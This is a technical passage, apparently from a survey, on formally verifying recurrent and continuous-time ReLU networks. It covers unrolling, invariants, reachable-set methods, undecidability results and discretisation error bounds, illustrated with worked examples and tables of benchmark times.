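The number of phases would matter less if good bounds settled most of them, but errors in the bounds accumulate over time. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give a small example with two inputs in [0, 1] at every step:

p = ReLU(x2 − x1)

q = ReLU(x1 + x2)

z_t = ReLU(p − q + z_{t−1}), with z_0 = 0

Since p is never larger than q, z stays at 0. Interval arithmetic puts p in [0, 1] and q in [0, 2], so it allows p − q to be as large as 1. The upper bound on z therefore grows by 1 at each step and reaches 3 after three steps, which is too loose to prove z_3 ≤ 2.

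The triangle relaxation does better. The sum in q is never negative, so q = x1 + x2, and the triangle for p gives p ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Therefore

p − q ≤ (1 − 3x1 − x2)/2 ≤ 1/2,

and the bound on z_T is T/2. This proves z_3 ≤ 2 but not z_5 ≤ 2. Fixing the phase of p at one step removes that step's error of 1/2, because p − q is then −2x1 or −(x1 + x2). To prove z_20 ≤ 2, a search that splits only on these units has to fix 16 of them, which makes 65,536 parts.

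A verifier that works step by step needs far fewer cases. Two cases show that z_1 = 0, and the next step starts from 0 again, so twenty steps take 40 cases. Unrolling hides this repetition because the feed-forward verifier receives one deep network and does not check for repeated steps.

A better encoding helps even if it doesn't exploit the repetition. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio write each hidden state in terms of the previous one instead of encoding the history again, so the integer program grows only linearly with T. Hosseini and colleagues later added bound propagation, which fixes some phases before the solver starts. They compared all three methods on a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units that steers a simulated lunar lander. The property limits the lander's angle after T steps, and the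 ranges cover three such limits.

| Steps | Unrolling (RNSVerify) | Hosseini and Lomuscio | With bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | at most 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414–440 s | 26–29 s | 0.2–15 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 6 | over 10,000 s | 93–114 s | 72–80 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

The paper claims a roughly tenfold speedup over the middle method at larger horizons, but the ten-step times differ by a factor of about four. All three methods slow down sharply as T grows, and none went past ten steps on this network.

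### An invariant that holds at every step

*Invariants*, which programmers have long used to reason about loops, exploit the repetition directly. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and, if true at one step, is also true at the next. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses an invariant to replace the unrolled network with a single copy.

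Take the neuron v_t = ReLU(v_{t−1} + x_t) again, with inputs in [−3, 3]. The property is that v stays below 16 for five steps. Write m for the remembered value v_{t−1}, and guess the invariant

m ≤ 3(t − 1).

The invariant holds at t = 1 because m = 0. If it holds at step t, the neuron outputs at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the invariant's bound on the remembered value at step t + 1. A feed-forward verifier can check this inductive step on a network with one ReLU that takes m, x and t as ordinary inputs, by searching for values that satisfy the invariant but give an output above 3t. The query must include t ≥ 1, which the paper's printed version omits. Without it, the check fails because t = −1, m = −10 and x = 0 satisfy the invariant but give an output of 0, which is above 3t = −3.

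A second query on the same small network proves the property. With t between 1 and 5, m is at most 12 and the output is at most 15. Neither query would be larger if the network ran for 500 steps.

The verifier still has to find the invariant. Jacoby and colleagues try bounds of the form α(t − 1) and search for α by bisection. α is too small if the inductive check fails, and too large if the check succeeds but the property does not follow. In the example, the check succeeds when α ≥ 3 and the property follows when 4α + 3 < 16, so any α with 3 ≤ α < 3.25 works.

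With several neurons, the bounds depend on each other. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(m1 + m2 − x) and another ReLU(−m1 + m2 + x), with x in [−3, 3] as before. The second neuron needs a slope of at least 3. With a slope of 3 there, the first neuron's sum can reach α(t − 1) + 3t, so its slope α must be at least 3t at every step t, which means at least 60 for a horizon of 20. Jacoby and colleagues use an integer-programming solver to find slopes that satisfy all the neurons' constraints at once.

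On a small speaker-recognition network, their tool settled a query with T = 180 in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify ran for 24 hours without an answer. They also tested six networks of about 220 neurons, over horizons of 2 to 20 steps. The tool proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness queries, with a median time of about five seconds, and did not resolve the other 931. These networks had only one or two recurrent layers with 2, 4 or 8 memory units each, and most of their neurons had no memory. Each query tested only whether the runner-up label could overtake the correct one, so a proof does not rule out misclassification as one of the other 18 speakers.

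Longer horizons produced fewer proofs. The allowed bounds grow with t, whereas real neuron values often level off. A neuron that halves its old value shows the problem:

v_t = ReLU(v_{t−1}/2 + x_t), with x_t in [−1, 1].

Its value never reaches 2. The best bound of the form α(t − 1) has α = 1, so at step 20 it still allows a remembered value of 19. The constant bound v ≤ 2 is much better. It holds at every step and is just as easy to check, since 2/2 + 1 = 2.

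### Propagating sets of states

One can instead compute the set of hidden states the network can reach at step 1, use it to compute the set at step 2, and so on. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) represent these sets as *star sets*. A star set contains every point obtained by adding multiples of some basis vectors to a centre, with linear constraints on the coefficients. A linear layer changes only the centre and the vectors, and a new input adds more vectors. As in the exact method of Antal and colleagues, the set splits in two at each undecided ReLU.

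This avoids building the unrolled network, but the number of stars can grow as fast as the number of phase patterns in that network. For n neurons and p output ReLUs, Tran and colleagues give a worst case of 2^(nT + p) stars at step T. The neuron that halves its old value reaches this rate, since an input of −1 always turns it off and an input of 1 always turns it on. After ten steps its hidden state takes 1,024 stars, although together they cover only the interval from 0 to about 1.998.

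Tran and colleagues report that their exact method is ten times as fast as RNSVerify. In the worst case, each additional time step multiplies the number of stars by 2^n, where n is the number of neurons. For a network with four neurons that is a factor of 16, which more than cancels a tenfold speedup. Their approximate version encloses undecided ReLUs instead of splitting them, and they report that it is 100 to 5,000 times as fast as earlier methods.

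*Hybrid zonotopes* keep all the cases in one set by including binary variables, as the mixed-integer encoding does. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, add one such variable per undecided ReLU, so the description grows linearly with their number. Checking whether the set touches an unsafe region can still take exponential time, because it requires solving a mixed-integer program. To reduce this time, a user can limit how many ReLUs are treated exactly. The method selects those whose triangles have the largest area and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest.

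Zhang and Xu's main example is a pair of carts joined by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 4 units models the carts, and another with 8 units controls them. Only nine ReLUs were undecided up to step 5, so exact computation was easy. They also compute sets backwards to find all initial states that lead into an unsafe region five steps later. They give no running times and no comparison with other tools, so the example shows that the method works on a small system but not how far it scales.

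### When the number of steps has no limit

According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing methods for recurrent networks mainly address robustness over a fixed horizon. But a controller may run indefinitely, and its user wants to know whether it ever enters an unsafe state. This question is decidable for a fixed number of time steps T, though answering it takes a lot of computation, but no algorithm can answer it correctly for every network when T has no limit.

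Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, give an easy-to-follow proof that uses *two-counter machines*. These are programs that store two non-negative integers and have three instructions besides "stop": add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter unless it is already 0, and jump to a given line if a counter is 0. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops.

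The proof builds a feed-forward ReLU network that executes one instruction per pass. Its three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, its three outputs are their new values, and the outputs become the next inputs. Subtraction is ReLU(c − 1). To select the right instruction, the network has to recognise the line number k, which for integers one can do with

ReLU(k − l + 1) − 2 ReLU(k − l) + ReLU(k − l − 1).

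This equals 1 if k = l and 0 for every other integer k. The program stops exactly when the network's first output reaches the number of the last line. Six hidden layers, integer weights and the single starting state (0, 0, 0) are enough, so the difficulty does not come from a large input region.

ReLUs are continuous, so they cannot round arbitrary real numbers down to integers. Hosseini and colleagues point out that an earlier undecidability proof failed because it assumed they could. Schilling and Zimmermann's construction avoids this error because its values are integers from the start.

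It does need counters of unlimited size. Bounding the neurons would not make the problem decidable, because recurrent networks whose units output z cut off at 0 and 1 can still simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had already proved this in the 1990s. (A pair of ReLUs computes the same function, as ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).) A neuron can store any number of bits in one fraction s between 0 and 1 by writing each bit as a base-4 digit, 1 for a 0 and 3 for a 1. Adding a bit β in front changes s to s/4 + (2β + 1)/4, and the first bit is 4s − 2 cut off at 0 and 1. The weights are rational and the values stay bounded, but the fractions need unlimited precision.

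Limiting the number of state variables does not help much either. Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon proved in 1994 that repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear map of the plane can simulate a Turing machine, so reachability is undecidable for such maps. The two state variables can encode the parts of the tape to the left and right of the machine's current position. The map itself may have many linear pieces.

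All three results assume exact arithmetic. A network on a real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could run it until a state repeats. But 16 neurons in single precision can have up to 2^512 states, too many for this to be practical.

Despite these results, if a piecewise-linear network can enter the unsafe region, computing its exact reachable set step by step will eventually show that it can. No procedure can detect every unsafe network and also recognise every safe one, but an invariant may still prove that a particular network is safe.

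Hosseini and colleagues look for one in two ways. The first collects the states reachable from the start until a step adds nothing new. For the neuron that halves its old value this never happens, because the upper end of its range goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and keeps rising. The second starts with all permitted states and applies the network repeatedly until every remaining state is safe. If the permitted range is [0, 10] and the property is v ≤ 3, the range shrinks to [0, 6], [0, 4] and then [0, 3]. All later values stay there, so only the first few steps from the actual starting state still need to be checked.

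They used these searches to prove that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. Each query took about 5 to 12 seconds. A network with one layer of 16 units failed, and some queries went unanswered for one with 32 units. The proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart and pole, because the true equations contain trigonometric functions.

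### Units that are not piecewise linear

The exact methods in this section require ReLUs or other units with finitely many linear pieces, which excludes many recurrent networks in use. The classic recurrent unit applies tanh, so even one step cannot be divided into finitely many linear pieces.

Two widely used designs, the *LSTM* (long short-term memory) and the *GRU* (gated recurrent unit), have a further difficulty. They control their memory with gates, which are sigmoid units with values between 0 and 1. An LSTM updates its memory c by

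c_t = f·c_{t−1} + i·g,

where f determines how much of the old memory to keep and i how much of the new value g to add. A GRU mixes old and new values in a similar way. Replacing the sigmoids by piecewise-linear functions does not make these networks piecewise-linear, because the gates multiply one variable by another. Along the line f = c, for instance, the product f·c is the parabola c².

Jacoby and colleagues left LSTMs and GRUs to future work. A verifier can enclose the curves and products in these networks between linear functions, as the 2019 tool POPQORN does. Such bounds are sound, but they introduce error at every unit and every step, including where a ReLU would have a fixed phase and add no error.

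## Continuous time: where the feed-forward procedure breaks

Unrolling needs a next step to copy, and some recurrent networks have none. In a continuous-time recurrent network (CTRNN), the state changes at every instant according to a differential equation:

x' = −x + W ReLU(x) + b.

Here x is the vector of neuron states, x' is its rate of change, W holds the weights and b holds a constant input to each neuron. The term −x makes a neuron without input decay towards 0. A CTRNN is a special case of a *neural ODE*, a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. The right-hand side is called the *vector field*.

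The property to prove depends on how the neural ODE is used. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, distinguish two cases. If a neural ODE replaces a stack of layers, as in a classifier, only the state at a fixed end time matters. If it models a process over time, the whole path matters. The usual property is then that no trajectory from a given starting region enters a bad region, either up to some time T or ever. Another is that the network settles, meaning that every trajectory stays in a target region from time T onwards. Both properties concern the *reachable set*, the set of all states the network can reach from the starting region at a given time or over a time interval.

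A feed-forward verifier is not enough to verify a CTRNN, even though the network's vector field is piecewise-linear. An example with two neurons shows why.

### Two neurons that rotate

Let W = [[1, −1], [1, 1]] and b = (2, −2). The equations are

x1' = −x1 + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) + 2

x2' = −x2 + ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 2.

Each phase pattern turns them into a linear system:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | x1' | x2' |
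|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 − x2 | x1 − 2 |
| on | off | 2 | x1 − x2 − 2 |
| off | on | 2 − x1 − x2 | −2 |
| off | off | 2 − x1 | −x2 − 2 |

While both states are positive, the point (x1, x2) circles counterclockwise around (2, 2) and returns to its starting position after 2π (about 6.3) time units. For example, the path from (3, 2) is x1 = 2 + cos t and x2 = 2 + sin t.

### Fixed phases no longer give a linear program

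In a feed-forward network, fixing every phase makes the output a linear function of the input, plus a constant. In a CTRNN, it makes the *rate of change* a linear function of the state. If D is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on, the equation becomes x' = Ax + b with A = WD − I, and its solution is

x(t) = e^(At) x(0) + ∫ e^(As) b ds, with s running from 0 to t.

The *matrix exponential* e^(At) is the sum I + At + (At)²/2 + …, and for the first row of the table it is a rotation by the angle t.

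If one pattern holds from the start up to a fixed time t, x(t) is still a linear function of x(0) plus a constant. A linear program could handle that case, except that the entries of e^(At) would have to be rounded. But when a property concerns the whole path, t becomes a variable, and x depends on t through exponentials, sines and cosines. Requiring the pattern to hold throughout also imposes infinitely many constraints, one for each instant.

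Once a phase changes on the way, x(t) is no longer linear in the starting state either. Consider a single neuron with

x' = −x + ReLU(x) + 1

that starts at −s, for some s between 0 and 1. While it is off, x' = 1 − x, so x(t) = 1 − (1 + s)e^(−t). It reaches zero at t = ln(1 + s). After that x' = 1, and therefore

x(1) = 1 − ln(1 + s).

Every trajectory that starts with s above 0 goes through the same two phases, off and then on, but its final state is a logarithmic function of its starting state. This function is curved even though the vector field has two linear pieces, and no finite division of the starting region makes it linear on every part.

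### Phase changes without limit

In a feed-forward or unrolled network, the number of ReLUs limits how many phases a verifier has to fix. In continuous time, a phase lasts only until the neuron's state crosses zero. The verifier has to work out the order and timing of the phase changes, and the architecture does not limit how many occur.

In the rotating network, both neurons stay on forever if the trajectory starts less than 2 away from (2, 2), but they keep switching if it starts farther away. In that case, it follows a circle that does not fit in the positive quadrant, so it crosses an axis and a neuron turns off. The dynamics in the other three rows of the table always bring it back to the quadrant. It can't enter the circle of radius 2, because that circle is also a trajectory and two trajectories of this equation never meet. So it is again on a circle that is too large and has to leave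 the quadrant again.

*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) describes ReLU vector fields as *hybrid automata*. A hybrid automaton is a finite graph in which every node, or mode, has its own differential equation. Each phase pattern that occurs becomes a mode, together with the polyhedron on which it holds, and edges connect neighbouring polyhedra. To find these patterns, Abate and colleagues search a tree that branches on the phase of each neuron, using linear programs to discard empty branches. This can save a great deal of work. In one network with 26 hidden ReLUs, only 8 of the 67 million possible patterns occurred.

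A CTRNN does not allow the same reduction. Its ReLUs act directly on the states, so the boundaries are the planes on which one state is zero, and each of the 2^n patterns has its own region. According to Abate and colleagues, tools for hybrid automata target models that rarely have more than a hundred modes, but a CTRNN with seven neurons already has 128. A verifier can drop modes only if the network is known never to reach them, which is part of what verification has to determine.

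### Does a trajectory ever meet a plane?

Even if no phase ever changes and there is only one starting state, it may be impossible to decide whether the trajectory enters the bad region.

The *continuous Skolem problem* is to decide whether a function that satisfies a linear differential equation, with given starting values, is zero at some time in a given interval. Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell (2015), in *On the Skolem Problem for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems*, explain that this is equivalent to deciding whether a linear system x' = Ax ever reaches a given hyperplane. A CTRNN can reproduce any such system with two neurons per variable, one holding x and the other −x, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). A verifier that could decide whether any given CTRNN ever reaches a given half-space would therefore solve the continuous Skolem problem.

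Nobody has found an algorithm for it. *The Continuous Skolem-Pisot Problem* (Bell, Delvenne and colleagues, 2008) shows how to decide several special cases and proves that a related question, whether f ever becomes negative, is NP-hard. Chonev and colleagues point out that the problem is open even for a bounded time interval. They give a procedure for this case that is correct assuming Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about the algebraic relations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials.

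The difficulty on a bounded interval comes from trajectories that touch the plane without crossing it. Suppose the rotating network starts at (2, 1) and the bad region is x1 ≥ 3. The distance to the region is 1 − sin t, which is zero at t = π/2 and positive just before and after. If the region began at 3.001 or 2.999, a computer could determine whether the trajectory reaches it by evaluating the distance at closely spaced times and using a limit on how fast it changes in between. Chonev and colleagues describe such a method and show that it always finishes, provided that f is not zero at either end of the interval and never touches zero without crossing it. With the boundary at exactly 3, each refinement shrinks the interval in which the answer is unknown but never eliminates it.

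A feed-forward verifier can resolve such borderline cases, at least in exact arithmetic, because a linear program with rational coefficients has a rational solution, which can be written exactly in finitely many digits as a fraction. The time at which a trajectory comes closest to a plane usually has no finite description of this kind.

With unlimited time, a trajectory can also keep approaching a plane without ever touching it. Four neurons can form two rotating pairs, one of which turns √2 times as fast as the other. The function

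f(t) = 2 − cos t − cos(√2 t)

is zero at t = 0 and never again, but it comes as close to zero as one likes. Chonev and colleagues reduce the unbounded problem to the bounded one when all frequencies are rational multiples of a single one, as in the two-neuron network, where one turn shows everything. They also manage it for two unrelated frequencies if the characteristic equation of the system has no repeated roots, which covers f. A method for two unrelated frequencies in general would bring a major advance in number theory, on how closely fractions can approximate algebraic numbers.

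Later work has not changed this picture much. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020) lists only very specific solved cases, such as systems of low dimension. It also suggests that a variant counting only genuine crossings is essentially as hard. The discrete Skolem problem, which asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever contains a zero, is also still open. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) reports that a general method exists only up to order 4, where the order is the number of earlier terms that determine the next one. *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 26 July 2026) describes the problem as open for many decades.

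AI systems have solved many old problems since then, so a survey from the summer could be out of date. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an October selection of results found by an internal OpenAI model, has no heading on the Skolem problem. That is weak evidence that the problem is still open, because the selection leaves out most of number theory.

The open problem does not prevent a proof that a particular network stays clear of a bad region by some margin for a limited time. But while it remains open, no verifier can be known to be complete, even without phase changes. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues therefore settle for a sound method that is incomplete because the set it computes may contain states the network cannot reach.

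### No layers to carry the bounds

Planet and its successors compute neuron ranges layer by layer, so each neuron's inputs already have bounds. In a CTRNN, every neuron can depend on every other at the same instant. Bounding x1 over the next 0.1 time units requires bounds on x2 over the same period, and these depend on x1.

One can resolve the circularity by guessing a range for each variable and then checking it. Suppose the rotating network starts at (3, 2), and the guess is that for the next 0.1 time units x1 stays in [2.95, 3] and x2 in [2, 2.15]. Inside this box, x1' = 2 − x2 lies in [−0.15, 0], and x2' = x1 − 2 lies in [0.95, 1]. Over 0.1 time units, x1 therefore stays in [2.985, 3] and x2 in [2, 2.1]. Both ranges lie within the guessed ones, which proves that the guess was right. If they did not, one would try a larger box or a shorter period.

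ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, faced the same circular problem on a larger scale, with a network that continuously steers a taxiing aircraft. They replace the network with a simpler model in each small cell of the state space. The model must be valid wherever the aircraft goes during a time step, but computing where it goes requires the model. They therefore simulate random trajectories, draw a region around them and enlarge it, then compute the reachable set and check that it stays inside the region. If it does not, they enlarge the region again and repeat.

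### The wrapping effect

The guess gives bounds for one short period. To bound the next period, we can put a box around the set at the end of the first and start again from that box. Interval arithmetic does this at every layer of a feed-forward network, but in the rotating network the method fails within a single rotation.

Take a small square with half-width r as the starting set. During each step the network rotates it by an angle θ without changing its size. The corners of the tilted square stick out, so the upright box around it has half-width

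r(cos θ + sin θ).

The next step treats the whole box as reachable, including the new corners, and rotates all of it. With 64 steps per turn, θ is 5.6 degrees and each step widens the box by 9.3%. After one turn the box is 300 times as wide as the starting set, while the true set is back where it began. This is the *wrapping effect*, which Ramon Moore, a pioneer of interval arithmetic, described in the 1960s.

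| Steps per turn | Width after one turn, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 |
| 16 | 72 |
| 64 | 300 |
| Limit of infinitely many steps | e^(2π), about 535 |

Numerical errors usually shrink when the steps get shorter, but here the result gets worse. (Four steps look perfect only because a square turned by 90 degrees is upright again. They say nothing about the states in between.)

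The inflated box also makes some phases undecided again. Suppose the starting square is centred on (3, 2) and has a half-width of 0.01. The true value of x2 never falls below 0.98, but after 53 of the 64 steps the box includes negative values of x2, so the verifier has to consider a second mode that the network never enters.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report a similar pattern for controllers that act at fixed intervals. The region that verifiers can prove safe gets smaller when a controller acts more often, even though engineers expect more frequent action to improve control. The researchers attribute this to the verifier's approximation error, which accumulates at every step, since a higher frequency means more steps over the same period.

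Boxes are still attractive because they take little computation. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) accept looser sets for speed in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*. Other tools use shapes that can rotate with the flow.

### Discretising and unrolling

A natural reply is to give up continuous time. *Euler's method* follows the current rate of change for a short time h and then recomputes it:

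x_(k+1) = x_k + h(−x_k + W ReLU(x_k) + b).

This is a discrete-time recurrent network, and unrolling N steps gives a feed-forward network with nN ReLUs. Such networks are common. A *residual network* (ResNet) adds the output of each block to its input, and *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) treats standard ResNets as Euler discretisations of neural ODEs.

This is the right approach when the deployed network is a program that takes Euler steps of fixed length, because the program runs the discretised network and the differential equation is only an idealisation of it. A complete verifier can then give exact answers about the program, apart from rounding. *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* introduces GAINS, a framework that also analyses the solver's computation. It uses solvers with variable but discrete time steps, represents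 their possible trajectories as a graph, and propagates bounds through the graph.

If the equation describes an analogue circuit or a physical process, the discretised network is only an approximation. In the rotating network, each Euler step follows a tangent to the circle and so ends slightly outside it. Each step multiplies the distance from (2, 2) by √(1 + h²). With 64 steps per turn, this distance grows by 36% in one turn. With 640 steps it grows by 3%, but the unrolled network has 1,280 ReLUs, more than four times as many as an ACAS Xu network. After ten turns of 640 steps each, the error is again 36%, and the network has 12,800 ReLUs.

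Such an error can make a true property appear false. Starting from (3, 2), x1 never exceeds 3 in the real network. In the 64-step version it reaches 3.36, so a verifier would report a counterexample to "x1 stays below 3.2". A user can detect this false alarm by simulating the network more accurately from the same starting point.

### A valid proof of a false statement

The opposite error is more dangerous. Consider one neuron with

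x' = −x + 2 ReLU(x), x(0) = 1.

The state stays positive, so x' = x, and x(1) = e, which is about 2.718. Ten Euler steps of length 0.1 give the recurrent network

v_(k+1) = 0.9 v_k + 0.2 ReLU(v_k), v_0 = 1,

which multiplies its value by 1.1 each time and ends at 1.1^10, or about 2.594.

The property "the final value is at most 2.65" is true of the unrolled network but false of the continuous-time network. A feed-forward verifier immediately proves it for the unrolled network, and could do so in exact arithmetic with a certificate that an independent program accepts. The proof is correct, but the step from one network to the other is not, and the verifier does not check that step. Running several verifiers on the unrolled network would not expose the error either, because they would all return the same correct result.

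### Bounding the discretisation error

To repair the argument, one has to add a bound on the difference between the two networks. Let M be an upper bound on the size of x'', the rate at which x' itself changes. One Euler step then makes an error of at most Mh²/2. Let L be a *Lipschitz constant* of the vector field, which means that for two states at distance r the rates of change differ by at most Lr. For a CTRNN, 1 + ‖W‖ is always large enough. An existing error can then grow by a factor of at most 1 + hL per step. Adding up the errors of all steps until time T gives

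error at time T ≤ (hM/2L)(e^(LT) − 1).

At a phase change x'' jumps, but the bound needs only a limit on its size, so ReLUs cause no difficulty here.

In the example with one neuron, L = 1 and M = e, so the error bound is 0.234 for ten steps. The actual error is 0.125. The verifier can therefore conclude only that x(1) ≤ 2.594 + 0.234, or about 2.83, which is true. With 40 steps, it can prove x(1) ≤ 2.75.

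Over longer periods, the factor e^(LT) dominates the bound. In the rotating network, on the circle of radius 1, both L and M are 1 as long as the states stay positive. With 640 steps, the bound after one turn is 2.6, while the actual error is 0.03. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 16,800 steps for one turn and 18 million for two. Unrolling this two-neuron system over two turns therefore produces a network with 36 million ReLUs. The bound assumes that nearby trajectories move apart as fast as L allows, but in a rotation they don't move apart.

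A tighter bound has to use more information about the network. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, compare a neural ODE x' = f(x) at time 1 with a residual network that has a single block, u + f(u). This amounts to one Euler step of length 1. By Taylor's theorem, the error has the form

½ f'(x) f(x),

where f' is the matrix of derivatives of f and x is some state on the path between time 0 and time 1. Sayed and colleagues first compute a set that contains all these paths, the *reachable tube*. They then enclose the values of the formula over the tube and add the result to the output set of the residual network.

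Sayed and colleagues tested this on a five-neuron tanh network, which has nearly the form of a CTRNN. Their error set extends at most 0.064 from zero in any direction. An older bound is larger by a factor of (e^L − 1)/L, which gives 0.64 for L = 3.62. With the smaller error set, they proved that the first two neurons of the neural ODE end in the safe region. They could not prove this with the older bound, because the enlarged set extended far beyond that region. The error set was needed because some simulated outputs of the neural ODE lay outside the set computed for the residual network.

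The derivation wrongly uses the same intermediate state for all neurons, whereas Taylor's theorem guarantees one only for each neuron separately. On the rotating network, a single step of length 1 from (3, 2) has an error of length 0.486, but the formula gives a vector of length 0.5 at every point on the path. The mistake does not affect the experimental numbers, because Sayed and colleagues finally enclose all errors in a box, which bounds each neuron's error separately.

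A more practical limitation is that the method needs the neural ODE's reachable tube before it can replace analysis of the neural ODE with analysis of the residual network. The end of that tube already encloses x(1), so one could compare it with the safe region directly. Going through the residual network helps only when the tube is tight enough for the error term but too loose to prove the property. The method can also verify a residual network by means of a neural ODE, and then the tube is used both for the error term and to prove the property. Sayed and colleagues assume a smooth vector field and leave ReLUs to later work, though they remark that bounded derivatives would be enough.

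A more accurate integration method can also reduce the error without adding steps. The midpoint method evaluates the vector field twice per step. With ten steps, it gives 2.714 in the one-neuron example, an error of 0.004, and the unrolled network is still piecewise-linear, with 20 ReLUs. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* notes that higher-order methods like this have tighter error bounds. But the standard bounds for these methods require higher derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at the moment a ReLU changes phase.

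### What carries over

The relaxations from feed-forward verification remain useful if one applies them to the vector field instead of the input-output map. Suppose a neuron's state lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The upper side of Planet's triangle and the parallel line through the origin, which Wong and Kolter use as a lower bound, enclose the ReLU in a band:

ReLU(x) = u(x − l/2)/(u − l) + d, with |d| ≤ −ul/(2(u − l)).

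For the range [−1, 1] this gives ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + d, where |d| ≤ 1/4. The one-neuron equation x' = −x + 2 ReLU(x) becomes x' = 1/2 + 2d, so x' lies between 0 and 1. This bound is correct because −x + 2 ReLU(x) equals |x|.

Doing this for every undecided neuron replaces the CTRNN with a linear system that has an unknown but bounded disturbance. Abate and colleagues prove in general that if the bound on the disturbance is at least as large as the approximation error, every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of the disturbed one. A proof that the disturbed system is safe therefore also applies to the original, but an unsafe trajectory of the disturbed system may not exist in the original.

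Abate and colleagues apply the principle in the other direction, to systems that are not neural networks. They train a small ReLU network to imitate the system's vector field, prove a bound on the error with an SMT solver, and then analyse the network as a hybrid automaton. On six systems, this method produced automata with 6 to 32 modes and proved safety over 1 to 2 time units, in 19 to 308 seconds. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the certified error of a network as a bounded disturbance. In the aircraft study, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use linear models with added uncertainty. Feed-forward verifiers can check that the uncertainty is large enough, because the check concerns one evaluation of the network over a region of states and does not involve time.

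In a feed-forward network, each undecided ReLU contributes its relaxation error once, but in continuous time the error acts as a disturbance for as long as the neuron's range includes zero. The dynamics may also amplify the error that has already accumulated.

Splitting also carries over. A verifier can divide the starting region and analyse each part separately, as BaB and ReluVal do with the inputs of a network. According to *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), earlier tools for neural ODEs computed a single reachable set and did not refine the input region if the result was inconclusive. Splitting on a phase is also possible, but the choice "neuron 1 is on" holds only for a limited time, so the verifier has to cut the reachable set along the plane x1 = 0 whenever the set crosses it, and follow both pieces.

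Splitting alone cannot make up for poor bounds. In the rotating network with 64 steps per turn, boxes become 300 times wider over one turn. Keeping the enclosure after one turn within twice the width of the starting square requires dividing each side of the square into about 300 parts. This gives 90,000 boxes for two neurons, and 300^n for n neurons with the same growth. A set that can rotate with the flow needs no splitting here.

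## Verifying a continuous-time network with reachable sets

Verifiers treat a CTRNN as a differential equation and compute a set that contains every state it can reach, because neither a finite list of phases nor a stack of layers describes it. The methods come mostly from research on physical systems, such as vehicles and circuits. They differ in how they represent sets of states and in what they guarantee.

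### The procedure

The user supplies a set of starting states, an unsafe region and a time horizon T. The verifier divides the horizon into short steps and repeats the following:

1. Find a region that contains all trajectories during the step, by guessing and checking as in the previous section.
2. Use bounds on the vector field in that region to enclose the states at the end of the step.
3. Enclose the states that occur during the step.
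4. Compare this enclosure with the unsafe region. If they do not overlap, continue from the set found in step 2.

If the verifier reaches T without an overlap, it has proved the network safe up to T. An overlap does not prove the network unsafe, because the enclosure may contain states that the network cannot reach.

For step 3, one can take the smallest convex set that contains the states at both ends of the time step and widen it by Mh²/8, where h is the length of the time step and M bounds the size of x''. In the rotating network from the previous section, on the circle of radius 1 with 64 time steps per turn, this adds only about 0.0012.

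A verifier can cover an unlimited time horizon if the reachable set returns to a set it has already covered, because no new states can be reached after that. For a taxiing aircraft, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divide the state space into cells, compute which cells can be reached from each one, and collect reachable cells until no new ones appear. The search must end because the number of cells is finite, but that number grows exponentially with the number of state variables, of which their aircraft has two.

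### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A *zonotope* is a set of the form

c + α1 g1 + … + αk gk, with every α between −1 and 1.

A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g1, …, gk, called generators. Two generators in the plane give a parallelogram, and three give a hexagon. A zonotope resembles the star sets used for discrete-time networks, but the only constraints on its coefficients are their ranges.

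A linear system maps one zonotope exactly to another by transforming the centre and generators. This avoids the wrapping effect in the rotating network. A square with half-width 0.01 around (3, 2) turns with the flow and has its original size after a full turn. With 64 steps, the enclosures never go above x1 = 3.012, which proves that the network never reaches x1 ≥ 3.05 during the turn.

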